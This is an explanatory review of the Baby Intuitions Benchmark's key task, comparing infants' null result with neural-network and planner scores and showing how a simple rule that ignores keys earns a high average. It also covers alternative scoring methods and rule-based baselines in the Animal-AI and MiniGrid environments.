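The task is based on a 2005 developmental study by Jessica Sommerville and Amanda Woodward, which showed that 12-month-old infants who watch someone pull a cloth understand the pull as a means of getting the out-of-reach toy resting on it. Gandhi and colleagues adapted this idea to a key and a barrier, which differ considerably from a cloth and a toy. A toy on a cloth moves when the cloth moves, and infants have handled plenty of cloths. In the grid, almost the only link between the key and the barrier is that the barrier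 disappears after the agent uses the key.

In 2021 the designers noted that nobody had yet tried their tasks on infants, and they wondered whether infants could follow events from above or would treat plain shapes without eyes as agents. *Evaluating infants' reasoning about agents using the Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* reports a pilot that tested 24 eleven-month-olds on each of two tasks, one about an agent's preferences and one about efficient movement. In both, the infants looked longer at the implausible outcome. The abstract concludes that these preliminary results validate BIB as a test for humans and AIs, but neither task involved a key.

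In the full study, *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) divided the benchmark into six tasks and tested 58 infants aged about 11 months, 48 of whom contributed results on the key task. The infants watched at home over Zoom while their caretakers kept their eyes closed. The last frame of each film stayed on the screen until the infant looked away for two seconds or until a minute had passed. An experimenter who did not know which film was playing recorded how long the infant looked.

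On the key task, the infants looked about equally long at both outcomes (F(1, 47) = 0.03, p = .853). If infants had no expectation, about 85 per cent of such experiments would produce a difference at least this large by chance.

The infants passed two of the other tasks. In the goal-directed task, an agent repeatedly went to the same one of two objects, then the objects swapped places. The infants looked longer when the agent went to the other object at the old location than when it followed its usual object to the new one (F(1, 47) = 4.09, p = .049). In the efficient-agent task, an agent first went round obstacles to reach an object, then the obstacles disappeared or changed. The infants looked longer when the agent took a familiar path that was now roundabout (F(1, 46) = 7.72, p = .008). These results largely settle the designers' earlier worries about plain shapes and the view from above.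 The infants' looking times did not differ reliably on the remaining three tasks, which concerned a new agent, an inaccessible goal and an agent that had been inefficient from the start.

### Why the infants may have failed

*Commonsense Psychology in Human Infants and Machines*, a preprint of the study by Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues, reports that each infant saw test films with either no barrier or an inconsequential one, never the blocking barrier. The plausible outcome was therefore always that the agent would go straight to the object. An infant with no idea what keys do could have expected that, so even a clear pass would have been weak evidence of means-end reasoning.

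The same detail makes the failure more puzzling, because infants who expect agents to take efficient paths should have been surprised by a trip to a useless key, whether or not they understood what the key had been for. They may not have seen the key as only a means to the object. In all eight films the agent had gone to the key first, and an agent that wanted both the key and the object would have done the same. An infant who thought the agent wanted the key would have been surprised when the agent ignored it.

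The preprint offers some support for this. Many infant experiments begin the test only when an infant's looking time has fallen to half its initial level, a sign that the infant has lost interest in the opening films. BIB always shows eight opening films, after which 21 infants had reached that level and 27 had not. The 21 looked longer when the agent went to the key (7.14 seconds, against 5.25 for the direct route). The other 27 looked longer when it went straight to the object (10.00 seconds, against 8.83 for the key). Together, the two groups average about 8.1 seconds for the key and 7.9 for the object, so opposite expectations could have cancelled out in the overall result.

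Stojnić and colleagues made this comparison only after they had seen the data, and the published article leaves it out of its discussion. Infants who lose interest quickly may differ from the rest in other ways. The pattern appeared in none of the other five tasks, which might mean the key films take longer to understand, or that the pattern arose by chance. Showing the films until each infant's attention had dropped would be a straightforward way to find out.

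Stojnić and colleagues suggest that the infants may not have understood what the key did or what the agent's final goal was. In earlier studies where infants recognised instrumental actions, the tool was either familiar, like a cloth, or one they had first used themselves, whereas the key was unfamiliar and the infants had not used it. They propose adding visible changes, such as making a tool or object change colour when the agent touches it, because such changes helped young infants understand unfamiliar actions in other experiments.

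This explanation is plausible but untested. The infants had already seen the barrier disappear eight times, which is itself a striking change, so a colour change would have to add something, perhaps by marking exactly when the agent's action takes effect. Letting infants work a similar lock by hand before they watch the films would test the explanation more directly.

Later work from the same group has turned to social behaviour. *An Infant-Cognition Inspired Machine Benchmark for Identifying Agency, Affiliation, Belief, and Intention* (Li, Yasuda and colleagues, 2024) presents eight new tasks for machines in the same style. In one, a second agent removes a barrier that keeps the first from its goal, and the observer should then expect the first agent to approach its helper. The observer has to recognise that removing the barrier was useful, but no agent removes a barrier for itself. *15‐Month‐Olds’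 Understanding of Imitation in Social and Instrumental Contexts* (Yasuda, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a study that used simple animations to test whether older infants see the same imitative movement as social or nonsocial depending on cues such as obstacles. Nobody appears to have repeated the key task with the changes proposed in 2023.

### What the null result can show

The result is good evidence that 11-month-olds who have watched eight films do not, as a group, look reliably longer when this agent fetches a useless key, but it is much weaker evidence that they cannot understand one action as a means to another. Sommerville and Woodward's 12-month-olds, who were slightly older, showed that understanding in a task with a cloth. Li and colleagues also describe a 2013 experiment by J. Kiley Hamlin in which 10-month-olds watched puppets remove doors. The infants were more likely to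 reach for a puppet that had unblocked another puppet's preferred object than for a puppet that had unblocked one it did not prefer. Both puppets removed a door, so the infants must have responded to what its removal made available.

Stojnić and colleagues argue that BIB's tasks look so alike that differences in visual or memory demands need not explain infants' failures. This argument works for features the tasks share, such as the view from above and testing over Zoom, but it is weaker for the key task, in which infants have to keep track of an agent, an object, a key, a lock and a barrier. The key task's test films also lasted only two seconds, while those for the other tasks lasted three or five. The preprint mentions the task's "more complex displays" as a possible reason for failure.

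To show that infants treat two tasks differently, a study also has to find that the gap in looking time differs reliably between them, not just that infants pass one and fail the other. Across all six tasks, the test for this difference gave p = .051, just missing the usual threshold of .05. The contrast between the infants' successes and their failure with the key is therefore less firm than it appears from the separate results.

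### Infant-level performance on a task infants did not pass

Infant studies and the benchmark measure performance differently, so it is hard to say whether a model has reached the level of an infant. Infant researchers compare a group's average looking times, and if the averages differ reliably, they conclude that infants in general have an expectation. A model instead receives a percentage of correct pairs. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that no measure would put infants' performance at 100 per cent.

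The two standards can differ widely. A network that guesses on 1,000 independent pairs will score between about 47 and 53 per cent in 95 out of 100 attempts. A score of 55 per cent would therefore be reliably above chance. By the logic of infant research, it would show that the network has an expectation, even though the network got 450 pairs wrong.

On the key task, the infants showed no preference between the outcomes, so a model that behaved just like them would score about 50 per cent. The model described in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Tan, Gothoskar and colleagues, 2022) gets 98.5 per cent of the pairs right, which is further from the infants' result than random guessing would be.

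Stojnić and colleagues had the same problem when they measured how closely three neural networks matched the infants. They put the networks' surprise and the infants' looking time on a common scale and calculated the typical gap between them across the six tasks. The closest network had a gap of 0.297, while a baseline that gave everything the same surprise score had a gap of only 0.143. Similarity to infants is therefore a poor target when infants showed no clear expectation on most of the tasks.

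A model's results on the goal-directed and efficient-agent tasks can be compared with infants' results, while the right answers on the key task come from the designers' analysis of what a sensible agent would do. That analysis is sound, since fetching a useless key wastes effort whether or not infants notice. But failing the key task does not show that a model does worse than an 11-month-old.

In 2021 Tianmin Shu and colleagues released AGENT, a benchmark of 3D animations that they had checked against adults' responses. The adult results do not fill the gap left by the infants, because none of AGENT's scenarios is about using one object to gain access to another. The Papers with Code entry *AGENT* (2021) lists four scenarios: goal preferences, efficient action, unobserved constraints, and trade-offs between cost and reward. According to Gandhi and colleagues, AGENT's training and test films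 also differ less from each other than BIB's do.

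## How a simple rule earns a high average

Between 2021 and 2023, researchers published scores on BIB's key task for several models, including the six in the table below. Gandhi and colleagues tested three of them, the neural networks BC-MLP, BC-RNN and Video-RNN, when they released the benchmark. *Comparing Intuitions about Agents’ Goals, Preferences and Actions* (Hein and Diepold, 2023) added a video transformer, and *Neural Reasoning About Agents’ Goals, Preferences, and Actions* (Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling, 2023) added a network called IRENE. These five learned from BIB's background episodes. The sixth, HBToM, is a planner into which Tan and colleagues wrote the rules of the grid. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each model was more surprised by the implausible film, where guessing would score 50.

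| Model | No barrier | Inconsequential barrier | Blocking barrier | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC-MLP | 98.8 | 55.2 | 47.1 | 67.0 |
| BC-RNN | 98.8 | 78.2 | 56.8 | 77.9 |
| Video-RNN | 99.7 | 77.0 | 62.9 | 79.9 |
| Video transformer | 97.9 | 91.9 | 64.2 | 84.7 |
| IRENE | 78.4 | 52.4 | 83.5 | 71.5 |
| HBToM | 98.8 | 97.0 | 99.7 | 98.5 |

Nobody appears to have published BIB results for a model from 2025 or 2026. *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* (Treger and Ullman, 2025) names only HBToM, the video transformer and IRENE in its review of models built for the benchmark. Newer tests inspired by infants measure other things. *BabyReasoningBench* (2026) is for language models trained on the kind of language young children hear, and *BabyVision* (2026) tests current image-reading models with 388 questions about telling shapes apart,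 tracking, spatial perception and visual patterns. How well a current model would do on the key films is unknown, so the scores in the table are better evidence about the test than about the present state of AI.

### How the models work

BC stands for behaviour cloning, learning from recorded examples to predict what an agent will do next. Both BC networks condense the eight opening films into a short list of numbers that describes the agent, combine this list with the current frame and predict the agent's next change of position. BC-MLP encodes moments from the films one at a time and averages the encodings, which discards their order. BC-RNN uses a recurrent network to process the moments in sequence. The order could matter a good deal in a task about keys, since the barrier disappears only after the agent has used the key.

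Video-RNN also reads the opening films in sequence and condenses them, but it predicts the whole next frame. Its surprise is the difference between predicted and actual pixels, so an unexpected change anywhere in the picture can raise it. All three networks follow a 2018 design by Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues for predicting an agent's behaviour from its past. Gandhi and colleagues also tested a fourth network, trained with a reward for closeness to the goal. It averaged 68.3 on the key task, and they left it out of their main comparison because it did about as well as the BC networks.

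A transformer compares the parts of its input with one another and learns which comparisons matter. BIB episodes can last two minutes, and comparing every part of every frame would take far too much memory. Hein and Diepold therefore kept only the three patches in each frame that had changed most since the previous frame. Their network compares the first frame of the test film with these patches from the opening films, then follows the test film step by step. It predicts the next frame and the agent's next position, but only the error in position counts as surprise.

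IRENE, short for Intuitive Reasoning Network, reads the data file that comes with each film, not the video itself. The file lists every item's type, position, colour and shape. From this list IRENE builds a graph, with items as points and relations such as "left of" or "next to" as links. A graph neural network passes information along the links, a transformer condenses the opening films, and a final network predicts the agent's next position.

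HBToM (hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind) calculates how an agent with a given goal would act. It infers from the opening films which object the agent prefers and how efficiently the agent moves. It then scores a test film by how far the agent's actions depart from those predicted by these inferences.

### A rule that ignores the key

Suppose an observer always expects the agent to go straight to the object and takes no notice of keys or barriers. None of the papers works out what this observer would score, but the arithmetic is short. The observer is right every time when there is no barrier or only a harmless one. In the blocking-barrier sub-test, where the agent goes to the key in both films, it can only guess, which earns 50 per cent. Its average is

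(100 + 100 + 50) / 3 = 83.3.

That beats every trained network in the table except the video transformer, which scores 1.4 points higher. IRENE has the best blocking-barrier score of the five networks but ranks fourth on the average, almost 12 points below a rule that ignores keys.

The video transformer's small lead depends on giving the three sub-tests equal weight. Bortoletto and colleagues list 999 videos for the sub-test with no barrier, 330 for the inconsequential barrier and 327 for the blocking barrier. If a tester pooled all the videos, the no-barrier sub-test, which is the easiest, would count for three fifths of the total. The rule would then score 90.1 per cent and the transformer 90.0.

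Gandhi and colleagues concluded from the separate scores, rather than the averages, that their networks relied on the rule of going directly to the object. Stojnić and colleagues later agreed that the networks did not understand instrumental actions. The rule fits some networks better than others. The transformer's scores of 97.9, 91.9 and 64.2 are fairly close to the 100, 100 and 50 that the rule would produce. BC-RNN and Video-RNN lose more than 20 points when a harmless barrier appears, which would not happen if they ignored barriers completely. The rule hardly fits BC-MLP at all. With 330 independent pairs, guessing will usually produce a score between about 45 and 55 per cent, so BC-MLP's 55.2 and 47.1 suggest that it has no useful expectation once a green barrier is in view.

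The same arithmetic applies to another BIB task, on efficient movement. In two of its sub-tests, a short path is plausible and a roundabout path implausible. In the third, the agent takes a roundabout path in both films, and the observer should be more surprised if the agent moved efficiently before. An observer that always expects the shortest path, whatever the agent did before, would again score 100, 100 and 50. Video-RNN scored 99.2, 99.9 and 50.1, an average of 83.1.

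The remaining scores show how unevenly the models do across the benchmark.

| Model | Prefers an object, not a place | New agent | Inaccessible goal | Short path (distance) | Short path (time) | Formerly inefficient agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC-MLP | 26.3 | 48.7 | 76.9 | 94.0 | 99.1 | 73.8 |
| BC-RNN | 48.3 | 48.2 | 81.6 | 92.8 | 99.1 | 56.5 |
| Video-RNN | 47.6 | 50.3 | 74.0 | 99.2 | 99.9 | 50.1 |
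| Video transformer | 80.8 | 49.2 | 85.5 | 97.5 | 99.7 | 34.1 |
| IRENE | 48.5 | 74.9 | 85.8 | 98.1 | 100.0 | 85.7 |
| HBToM | 99.7 | 99.2 | 99.7 | 94.9 | 97.2 | 96.6 |

Scores well below 50 are also informative, because a model must be consistent to be wrong that often. BC-MLP scored 26.3 on the preference task because it usually expected the agent to return to the same location even after the objects had swapped places. BC-RNN and Video-RNN used a different rule on this task, predicting in about 70 per cent of trials that the agent would go to the closer object.

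### What IRENE learned about barriers

IRENE's 83.5 on blocking barriers is almost 20 points above the next best trained network. Bortoletto and colleagues take this as a sign that IRENE relies less on the go-to-the-object rule, and they attribute its low scores on the other two sub-tests to giving up the rule. This explanation is incomplete, because an observer that understood barriers would not need the rule to pass the inconsequential-barrier sub-test. It would expect the agent to walk to the object because the barrier was out of the way. IRENE scored 52.4 on that sub-test, no better than guessing.

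IRENE may loosely follow the rule "if there is a green barrier anywhere, expect the agent to go to the key". Followed strictly, this rule scores 100 when there is no barrier and 0 when there is a harmless one. On blocking barriers it scores 100 or 50, depending on whether the implausible film has no barrier or a harmless one, which is unclear from the published descriptions. IRENE scored 52.4 on harmless barriers, so it does not follow the rule strictly.

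A weaker version fits much better. Suppose a network predicts that the agent will go to the object when no green barrier is in view, but treats the object and the key as equally likely targets when one is. If the object is directly to the right and the key directly to the left, the network minimises its expected error in the barrier case by predicting no movement. A step in either direction then gives a mean squared error of (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. Without a barrier, the network predicts a full step to the right, so a step towards the key gives an error of 2.

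When both films have a harmless barrier, the error is 0.5 for each and the network has to guess. In the blocking-barrier sub-test, if the implausible film has no barrier, the error is 0.5 for the plausible film and 2 for the implausible one, so the network is right. Its three scores are 100, 50 and 100, which also average 83.3. IRENE's 78.4, 52.4 and 83.5 look like a noisy version of this pattern. A network could therefore do very well on blocking barriers just by detecting a barrier, without determining whether it blocks anything.

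If the harmless barrier was still present in the implausible films, IRENE must have responded to the barrier's position, which would be more impressive. But it would then be puzzling that this ability did not help when the agent had a clear path to the object.

The training data probably explain this. Bortoletto and colleagues retrained IRENE on all 15 combinations of the four kinds of background episode. Four of these combinations are enough to show the pattern.

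| Background episodes used | No barrier | Inconsequential barrier | Blocking barrier | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four kinds | 78.4 | 52.4 | 83.5 | 71.5 |
| Key and barrier only | 78.5 | 52.1 | 84.4 | 71.7 |
| All except key and barrier | 84.8 | 92.7 | 63.6 | 80.4 |
| One agent walking to one object | 89.8 | 95.5 | 75.8 | 87.0 |

Removing the only episodes that contained a key raised the average on the key task by almost 9 points. The scores of all 15 combinations divide according to whether they included those episodes. The eight that included them scored between 52.1 and 53.6 on harmless barriers and between 82.6 and 84.4 on blocking ones. The seven that left them out scored at least 73.6 on harmless barriers and at most 75.8 on blocking ones.

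IRENE learned from the key episodes that green barriers and trips to the key go together. It could not learn from them when the trip is unnecessary, because they include no such case. Bortoletto and colleagues similarly point out that the networks trained without these episodes had learned nothing about blocking barriers, and that ignoring barriers is an effective rule on two of the three sub-tests.

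The strangest result is in the last row of the table, where a network trained only on films of an agent walking to an object got the highest average of any trained network under the benchmark's standard measure of surprise. Its 75.8 on blocking barriers is too high for a network that ignores barriers. Its training films contain fixed walls, so it may have become less sure of a direct walk whenever something surrounded the object, which would make any other movement less surprising. Nobody has tested this explanation. The network could also have learned how the key works from the eight opening films of each test episode, but it would be odd if a network understood those films better for having had no training with keys.

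Bortoletto and colleagues also altered the graph itself. With only links between neighbouring items, the scores for no barrier and for blocking barriers also fell to about 50. With only links that hold at any distance, such as "left of", the scores were much the same as with the full graph. IRENE evidently needs information about the wider layout to do better than chance, but this information was not enough for it to recognise a harmless barrier.

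### A key that vanishes too soon

The video transformer has the best average of the five networks in their standard form. Hein and Diepold's network predicts both the agent's position and the next frame, so they could also inspect the predicted frames, which contained two revealing mistakes.

The network usually predicted that the key would disappear at the agent's first step, even though the agent had not picked it up. In 47 per cent of cases it also predicted the key's location as at least a possible position for the agent after that step, although the key was usually far away. Towards the end of the film it often predicted that the green barrier would disappear, even when the agent had not put the key in the lock.

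Both mistakes make sense as habits from the background episodes, where the key is always next to the agent, so the agent's first step always reaches the key. The barrier has always gone by the time the agent arrives at the object. The network seems to have learned when these events happen in a film rather than what causes them. Hein and Diepold checked this by removing one patch of the test film at a time to see which patches affected the prediction error most. In the plausible films, those patches usually showed the agent's first and last steps, not the moment when it used the key.

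Hein and Diepold also trained simple linear models to read the positions of the agent, the object, the key and the lock from the network's internal activity. In the part of the network that follows the test film, the key and the lock were easier to locate than the agent or the object. They suggest this is because the agent waits at the lock while the barrier fades, so predicting the agent's position often means predicting the lock's position. A network can therefore track a key's position well without having learned what the key does.

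The transformer's score also depends heavily on how the testers define surprise. It averages 84.7 when surprise is the largest error in the film, but the same trained networks average 92.6 when surprise is the mean error over the whole film. Hein and Diepold report only these averages in their results table, but Bortoletto and colleagues published the separate scores for the transformer and for IRENE.

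| Model and measure | No barrier | Inconsequential barrier | Blocking barrier | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video transformer, largest error | 97.9 | 91.9 | 64.2 | 84.7 |
| Video transformer, mean error | 98.7 | 96.9 | 82.1 | 92.6 |
| IRENE, largest error | 78.4 | 52.4 | 83.5 | 71.5 |
| IRENE, mean error | 83.8 | 52.4 | 99.4 | 78.5 |

Most of the gain is on blocking barriers, where the two films have different layouts and averaging out an odd frame helps most. A pure go-to-the-object rule can't easily explain the transformer's 82.1, so the model must have picked up some difference between the two scenes. The predicted frames suggest that this difference need not have involved the key's function. IRENE's scores move even closer to the pattern of 100, 50 and 100, with near-perfect scores on blocking barriers and no improvement on harmless ones.

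Neither the largest error nor the mean error is clearly the correct measure. Gandhi and colleagues chose the largest error because the alternatives gave their networks consistently lower scores, while the mean gives the transformer higher scores on most tasks. BIB's background episodes contain no implausible films, so a developer can't use them to choose between the measures before testing. If each team picks whichever measure gives the higher test score, the scores used to compare models will all be a little too high.

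Hein and Diepold, who reported the transformer's results, swap the labels "expected" and "unexpected" in places, including the caption that defines their accuracy score. The scores here follow Gandhi and colleagues, who count a model as right if its measured surprise is higher for the implausible film.

### A planner that knows the rules

HBToM scores at least 97 on all three sub-tests, and neither of the simple rules can do that. It starts from the cost of reaching the goal. A horizontal or vertical move costs 1, a diagonal move costs √2, and picking up or using a key costs 1. For each action a in a state s, a search finds the cheapest way to the goal that begins with that action. Q(s, a) is the negative of its total cost. The model then assumes that the agent chooses its actions with the probabilities

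π(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′)),

where the sum runs over all the actions a′ that are available. The number β measures the agent's efficiency. At β = 0 the agent moves at random, and the larger β becomes, the more reliably it takes the cheapest route. The formula is known as a softmax, because it favours the best option without always choosing it.

The numbered corridor from the first section shows what this does with a key. The object is at cell 0, the agent at cell 6, the lock at cell 9 and the key at cell 11. Counting only moves, and with a barrier at cell 1, reaching the object takes 16 moves if the agent first steps towards the key and 18 if it first steps towards the object. If these are its only options and β is 0.8, the highest value that Tan and colleagues allow, the probability that it steps towards the key is

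exp(−12.8) / (exp(−12.8) + exp(−14.4)) = 0.83.

Without the barrier, the two routes take 8 and 6 moves, and the probability falls to 0.17. The difference compounds with each step, so the probability that the agent walks all five cells to the key is about 0.40 with the barrier and about 0.0001 without it. The walk is therefore roughly 3,000 times more likely when the agent needs the key. A harmless barrier does not change the length of either route, so the planner acts as it would without one.

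The model is not given β in advance. It starts with several possible values and updates their probabilities over the opening films, in which the agent always moves sensibly. If the agent then makes a pointless trip to the key, the model revises its estimate of the agent's efficiency, and the size of that revision is one of its three measures of surprise. The second is how much its estimate of the agent's goal changes, and the third is how improbable the agent's movements are under the model as a whole. HBToM converts each measure into a plausibility rating between 0 and 1 and multiplies the three ratings, so a single serious surprise is enough to make a film implausible.

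Bortoletto and colleagues left HBToM out of their comparison because of its strong assumptions and its tailor-made definition of surprise. Tan and colleagues used a standard planning language to write the rules of the grid into HBToM, including the rule that a key in the lock removes the barrier. The trained networks had to learn that rule from examples. HBToM's near-perfect score therefore doesn't show whether a system could learn what a key is for by watching one being used.

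The objection about surprise also has some force. To convert the three measures into ratings, Tan and colleagues needed examples of implausible behaviour, which the background episodes lack. They generated 220 synthetic episodes that resembled BIB's test episodes, tuned the ratings on those, and then adjusted the third measure by hand. The trained networks had no implausible examples to learn from. But the tuning set only six numbers, two for each measure, far too few to store the answers to hundreds of pairs. It could improve the balance between the measures, but only the search could show that a walk to the key is wasteful in one layout and necessary in another.

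A third objection is that HBToM takes a list of objects as input instead of pictures. This applies equally to IRENE, which uses the same data files. IRENE still could not recognise a harmless barrier, so identifying objects from pictures was not its main difficulty.

Building in this kind of structure also has advantages. HBToM computes what the key makes possible in each scene, which is means-end reasoning in a quite literal sense, even though people supplied the facts it reasons from. It can handle arrangements of barriers unlike any it has seen, and it did not need the 28,000 background episodes. When it rates a film as implausible, a researcher can check whether the agent's goal or its efficiency was responsible. BIB's designers also permit built-in knowledge, since infants may bring some to the laboratory too.

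Treger and Ullman provide some evidence that a small amount of structure can help a network learn. They trained two versions of a network to predict whether an actor would go left or right after two objects had swapped places. Animate actors followed the object they had gone to before, and inanimate ones repeated their old path. One version also received a label marking each actor as animate or inanimate, with no hint of what the label meant. With 320 training examples, the labelled version predicted every test case correctly, while the unlabelled version predicted about 80 per cent correctly. With four times as many examples, the unlabelled version reached only 87 per cent.

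This is a fair argument for teaching simple concepts before complex ones, but the label reveals a good part of the answer because it indicates which of two rules applies. A comparable label in the key task would indicate whether the barrier was in the way, which the observer is supposed to work out.

Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their approach requires someone to describe how the environment works and how agents in it behave, which becomes harder as environments become more realistic and goals more complex. In a small grid with one kind of lock, this description takes only a few lines. Hein and Diepold suggest combining the two approaches, so that a network learns from data while an explicit model of agents makes it more robust.

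### Other ways to add up the scores

A rule that ignores keys averages 83.3 partly because of how BIB combines its sub-tests. The next table applies four scoring methods to the published results, using the largest-error scores for the trained networks. None of the papers reports results for the last three methods.

| Model | Mean | Lowest sub-test | All three right (possible range) | Gain over the object rule |
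|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always expect the object | 83.3 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0.00 |
| BC-MLP | 67.0 | 47.1 | 1.1–47.1 | −0.98 |
| BC-RNN | 77.9 | 56.8 | 33.8–56.8 | −0.33 |
| Video-RNN | 79.9 | 62.9 | 39.6–62.9 | −0.21 |
| Video transformer | 84.7 | 64.2 | 54.0–64.2 | 0.08 |
| IRENE | 71.5 | 52.4 | 14.3–52.4 | −0.71 |
| HBToM | 98.5 | 97.0 | 95.5–97.0 | 0.91 |

The mean uses all the data and is less affected by chance than any single sub-test. But it lets a model offset a chance-level score on one sub-test with easy points on another, and it depends on how many easy sub-tests the designers included. If BIB had a fourth sub-test in which the direct route was again the plausible one, the object rule's average would rise to 87.5 even though the rule itself had not changed.

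Using the lowest sub-test score instead of the average keeps a simple rule from scoring high. The object rule drops from 83.3 to 50, as does the weaker barrier rule, which scores 100, 50 and 100 on the sub-tests. But a model's result then rests on only a third of the evidence. BC-RNN and IRENE score only about 4 points apart, although BC-RNN has trouble with blocking barriers and IRENE with harmless ones. The lowest of several noisy scores also tends to be too low, and one badly designed sub-test could determine a model's result.

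A stricter test still is to give credit only when a model is right about the same layout with a missing, a harmless and a blocking barrier. The published percentages give only a range for this score, because they don't show whether a model's mistakes fall on the same layouts. If BIB's episodes came in matched sets of three, IRENE would be wrong on 21.6 per cent of the episodes with a missing barrier, 47.6 per cent of those with a harmless one and 16.5 per cent of those with a blocking one. If no two mistakes fell in the same set, 85.7 per cent of the sets would contain a mistake and 14.3 per cent would be entirely right. If the mistakes overlapped as much as possible, 52.4 per cent would be entirely right.

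A model that guesses would get 12.5 per cent of such sets right, so a high score is much less likely to be luck. But the method can make a decent model look poor, because one that is right 90 per cent of the time in each condition, with unrelated mistakes, would score only 73 per cent. The method also requires matched episodes, and the very different numbers of videos in the three sub-tests suggest that BIB doesn't have a full set of them.

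The last column compares a model with the best simple rule. If s is the model's average and h the rule's, both written as fractions, the gain is

(s − h) / (1 − h).

A model that does no better than the rule scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. With h at 0.833, the video transformer scores 0.08, or 0.56 if its surprise is measured as the mean error, and HBToM scores 0.91. This figure is the easiest to interpret because it measures how much a model adds to a one-line rule.

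The formula has three serious weaknesses. Someone has to think of the best rule first, and a cleverer rule discovered later would lower every score. The formula also exaggerates small differences, because each point on the average becomes six points of gain. Finally, it relies on the mean, so it puts IRENE at −0.71, far below the object rule, even though IRENE learned something about green barriers that the object rule leaves out. The same formula gives IRENE 0.67 and the transformer 0.28 when applied to blocking barriers alone, where the object rule scores 50.

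For BIB, it would be most useful to publish all three sub-test scores next to those of the simple rules, and to use the lowest if one number is needed. But no scoring method can push the object rule below 50 on the present films, because none of them shows an agent skipping a step it needs. A fourth sub-test could pair a film in which the agent ignores the key and walks up to an enclosed object with one in which it fetches the key. The object rule would get every such pair wrong, so its lowest score would fall to 0. The strict rule "if there is a green barrier anywhere, expect the key" would get every pair right, but it already scores 0 on harmless barriers.

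## Trained agents and hand-written rules in simulated worlds

A model that only watches can ignore keys and still rank most of BIB's films correctly, but an agent that has to act cannot get past a locked door if it ignores them. Tests that require action therefore detect the rule "always go to the goal" without special scoring. They are much worse at detecting the rule "always fetch the key first", because an agent that fetches a key it does not need usually still reaches the goal.

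To measure directly how well simple rules perform, researchers have written them as programs and run them through the same tests as trained agents. They did this in the Animal-AI Environment, a simulated 3D arena with tasks taken from animal experiments.

### An arena modelled on the animal laboratory

*The Animal-AI Environment* (Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2019) describes a square arena 40 units wide, in which the agent is a ball one unit across. Experimenters can add ramps, pushable blocks, and opaque or transparent walls and tunnels. Food comes as coloured spheres. Touching a green sphere ends the episode, touching a yellow one usually adds to the score without ending the episode, and touching a red one ends it with a loss. The simulation includes gravity and friction, so an agent can knock food off a ledge or drag it out with a U-shaped block.

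The agent sees the arena from where it stands and senses its speed. At each step it can push itself forwards, backwards or not at all, and turn six degrees left or right, or not at all, giving nine possible actions. It has no hands. The arena has no keys, and the closest equivalents are a block that frees the food, a ramp that leads up to it and, in later versions, a button that produces it.

Each step costs 1/T, where T is the time limit. An agent that reaches food worth r after t steps therefore ends with

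r − t/T,

and it passes if this total is above a pass mark set for that test.

The test collection in *The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition* (Crosby, Beyret and colleagues, 2020) has 300 tasks in three variants each, or 900 tests. Sixty teams spent four months training agents for it in 2019. The teams knew which objects could appear and could build any training arenas they liked, but the organisers kept the tests secret. The organisers borrowed this precaution from animal research, where experimenters often count only an animal's first encounter with a new apparatus.

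### Grids with keys and doors

MiniGrid, a family of simulations that includes the *Door Key* and *Key Corridor* tasks, replaces physics with a few fixed rules. The agent sees a seven-by-seven patch of cells, and according to *Exploring through Random Curiosity with General Value Functions* (2022) it cannot see behind walls or closed doors. It can turn left or right, move forward, pick up an object, drop it or use it. A key opens only a door of its own colour. Each episode has a new layout, and the agent succeeds if it reaches the goal square or picks up the target object before it runs out of steps.

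The hardest layouts combine several preparatory steps. *Variable-Agnostic Causal Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses some that resemble *Blocked Unlock Pickup*, with a ball in front of the locked door. One also contains a second ball and a key as distractions.

None of the early steps earns a reward, which is why *Rank the Episodes* (2021) calls *Key Corridor* extremely difficult for reinforcement learning alone. If a small layout had only one solution, 12 actions long, an agent choosing at random among six actions would find it about once in 6¹², or 2.2 billion, attempts. Real layouts have many solutions, so the odds are better, but an agent that relies on chance to find its first reward can still take a very long time.

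Researchers often help agents by rewarding intermediate steps, but this can make the task a poor test of instrumental action. If an agent is rewarded for picking up the key, getting the key becomes a goal in itself. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) tests a more general bonus in these grids. The bonus is for empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions can influence what happens next. An agent rewarded for empowerment might collect keys even if it had no goal behind the door.

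Instructions can also reveal the solution. *Reward Shaping and Action Masking for Compositional Tasks using Behavior Trees* (2026) uses *Door Key* on a 16-by-16 grid, but the accompanying text includes the instruction to use the key to open the door. A system that reads this text does not have to work out what the key is for.

### How far steering towards food gets

Crosby and colleagues included a hand-written rule in the competition as a baseline. It adds up the colours in the left and right halves of the picture and steers towards good food and away from bad. It has no memory and ignores walls. The table compares its pass rate with those of the entrants that beat it overall.

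| Category | Tests | Steering rule | Average of better entrants | Best entrant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 162 | 56.7 | 61.0 | 75.6 |
| Y-shaped mazes | 69 | 72.5 | 76.3 | 88.4 |
| Detours | 45 | 0.0 | 17.5 | 31.1 |
| Radial mazes | 54 | 7.4 | 30.5 | 51.9 |
| Working out where food must be | 27 | 0.0 | 14.3 | 25.9 |
| Waiting for better food | 30 | 32.1 | 29.0 | 50.0 |
| Support and gravity | 27 | 40.7 | 30.6 | 44.4 |
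| Food that goes out of sight | 90 | 0.0 | 8.0 | 25.6 |
| Choosing the larger amount | 90 | 41.1 | 40.7 | 50.0 |
| Tool use | 126 | 0.8 | 3.4 | 9.5 |
| Changed appearance | 90 | 26.7 | 35.0 | 54.4 |
| Lights going out | 90 | 28.9 | 40.5 | 57.8 |

When results are weighted by the number of tests, the rule passes about 28 per cent of the collection, and the entrants that beat it pass about 35 per cent on average. The gap would be smaller if the average included entrants that lost to the rule. About 70 per cent of the rule's passes come from the introductory tests, the Y-shaped mazes and the choices between amounts.

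The rule does slightly better than the better entrants did on average at waiting for better food and at choosing the larger amount, and clearly better in the support and gravity category, where the food is often above the ground. Many trained agents failed to recognise food in the top half of their view, apparently because they had trained mostly with food on the floor. The rule adds up colours on the left and right, so the height of the food does not affect it.

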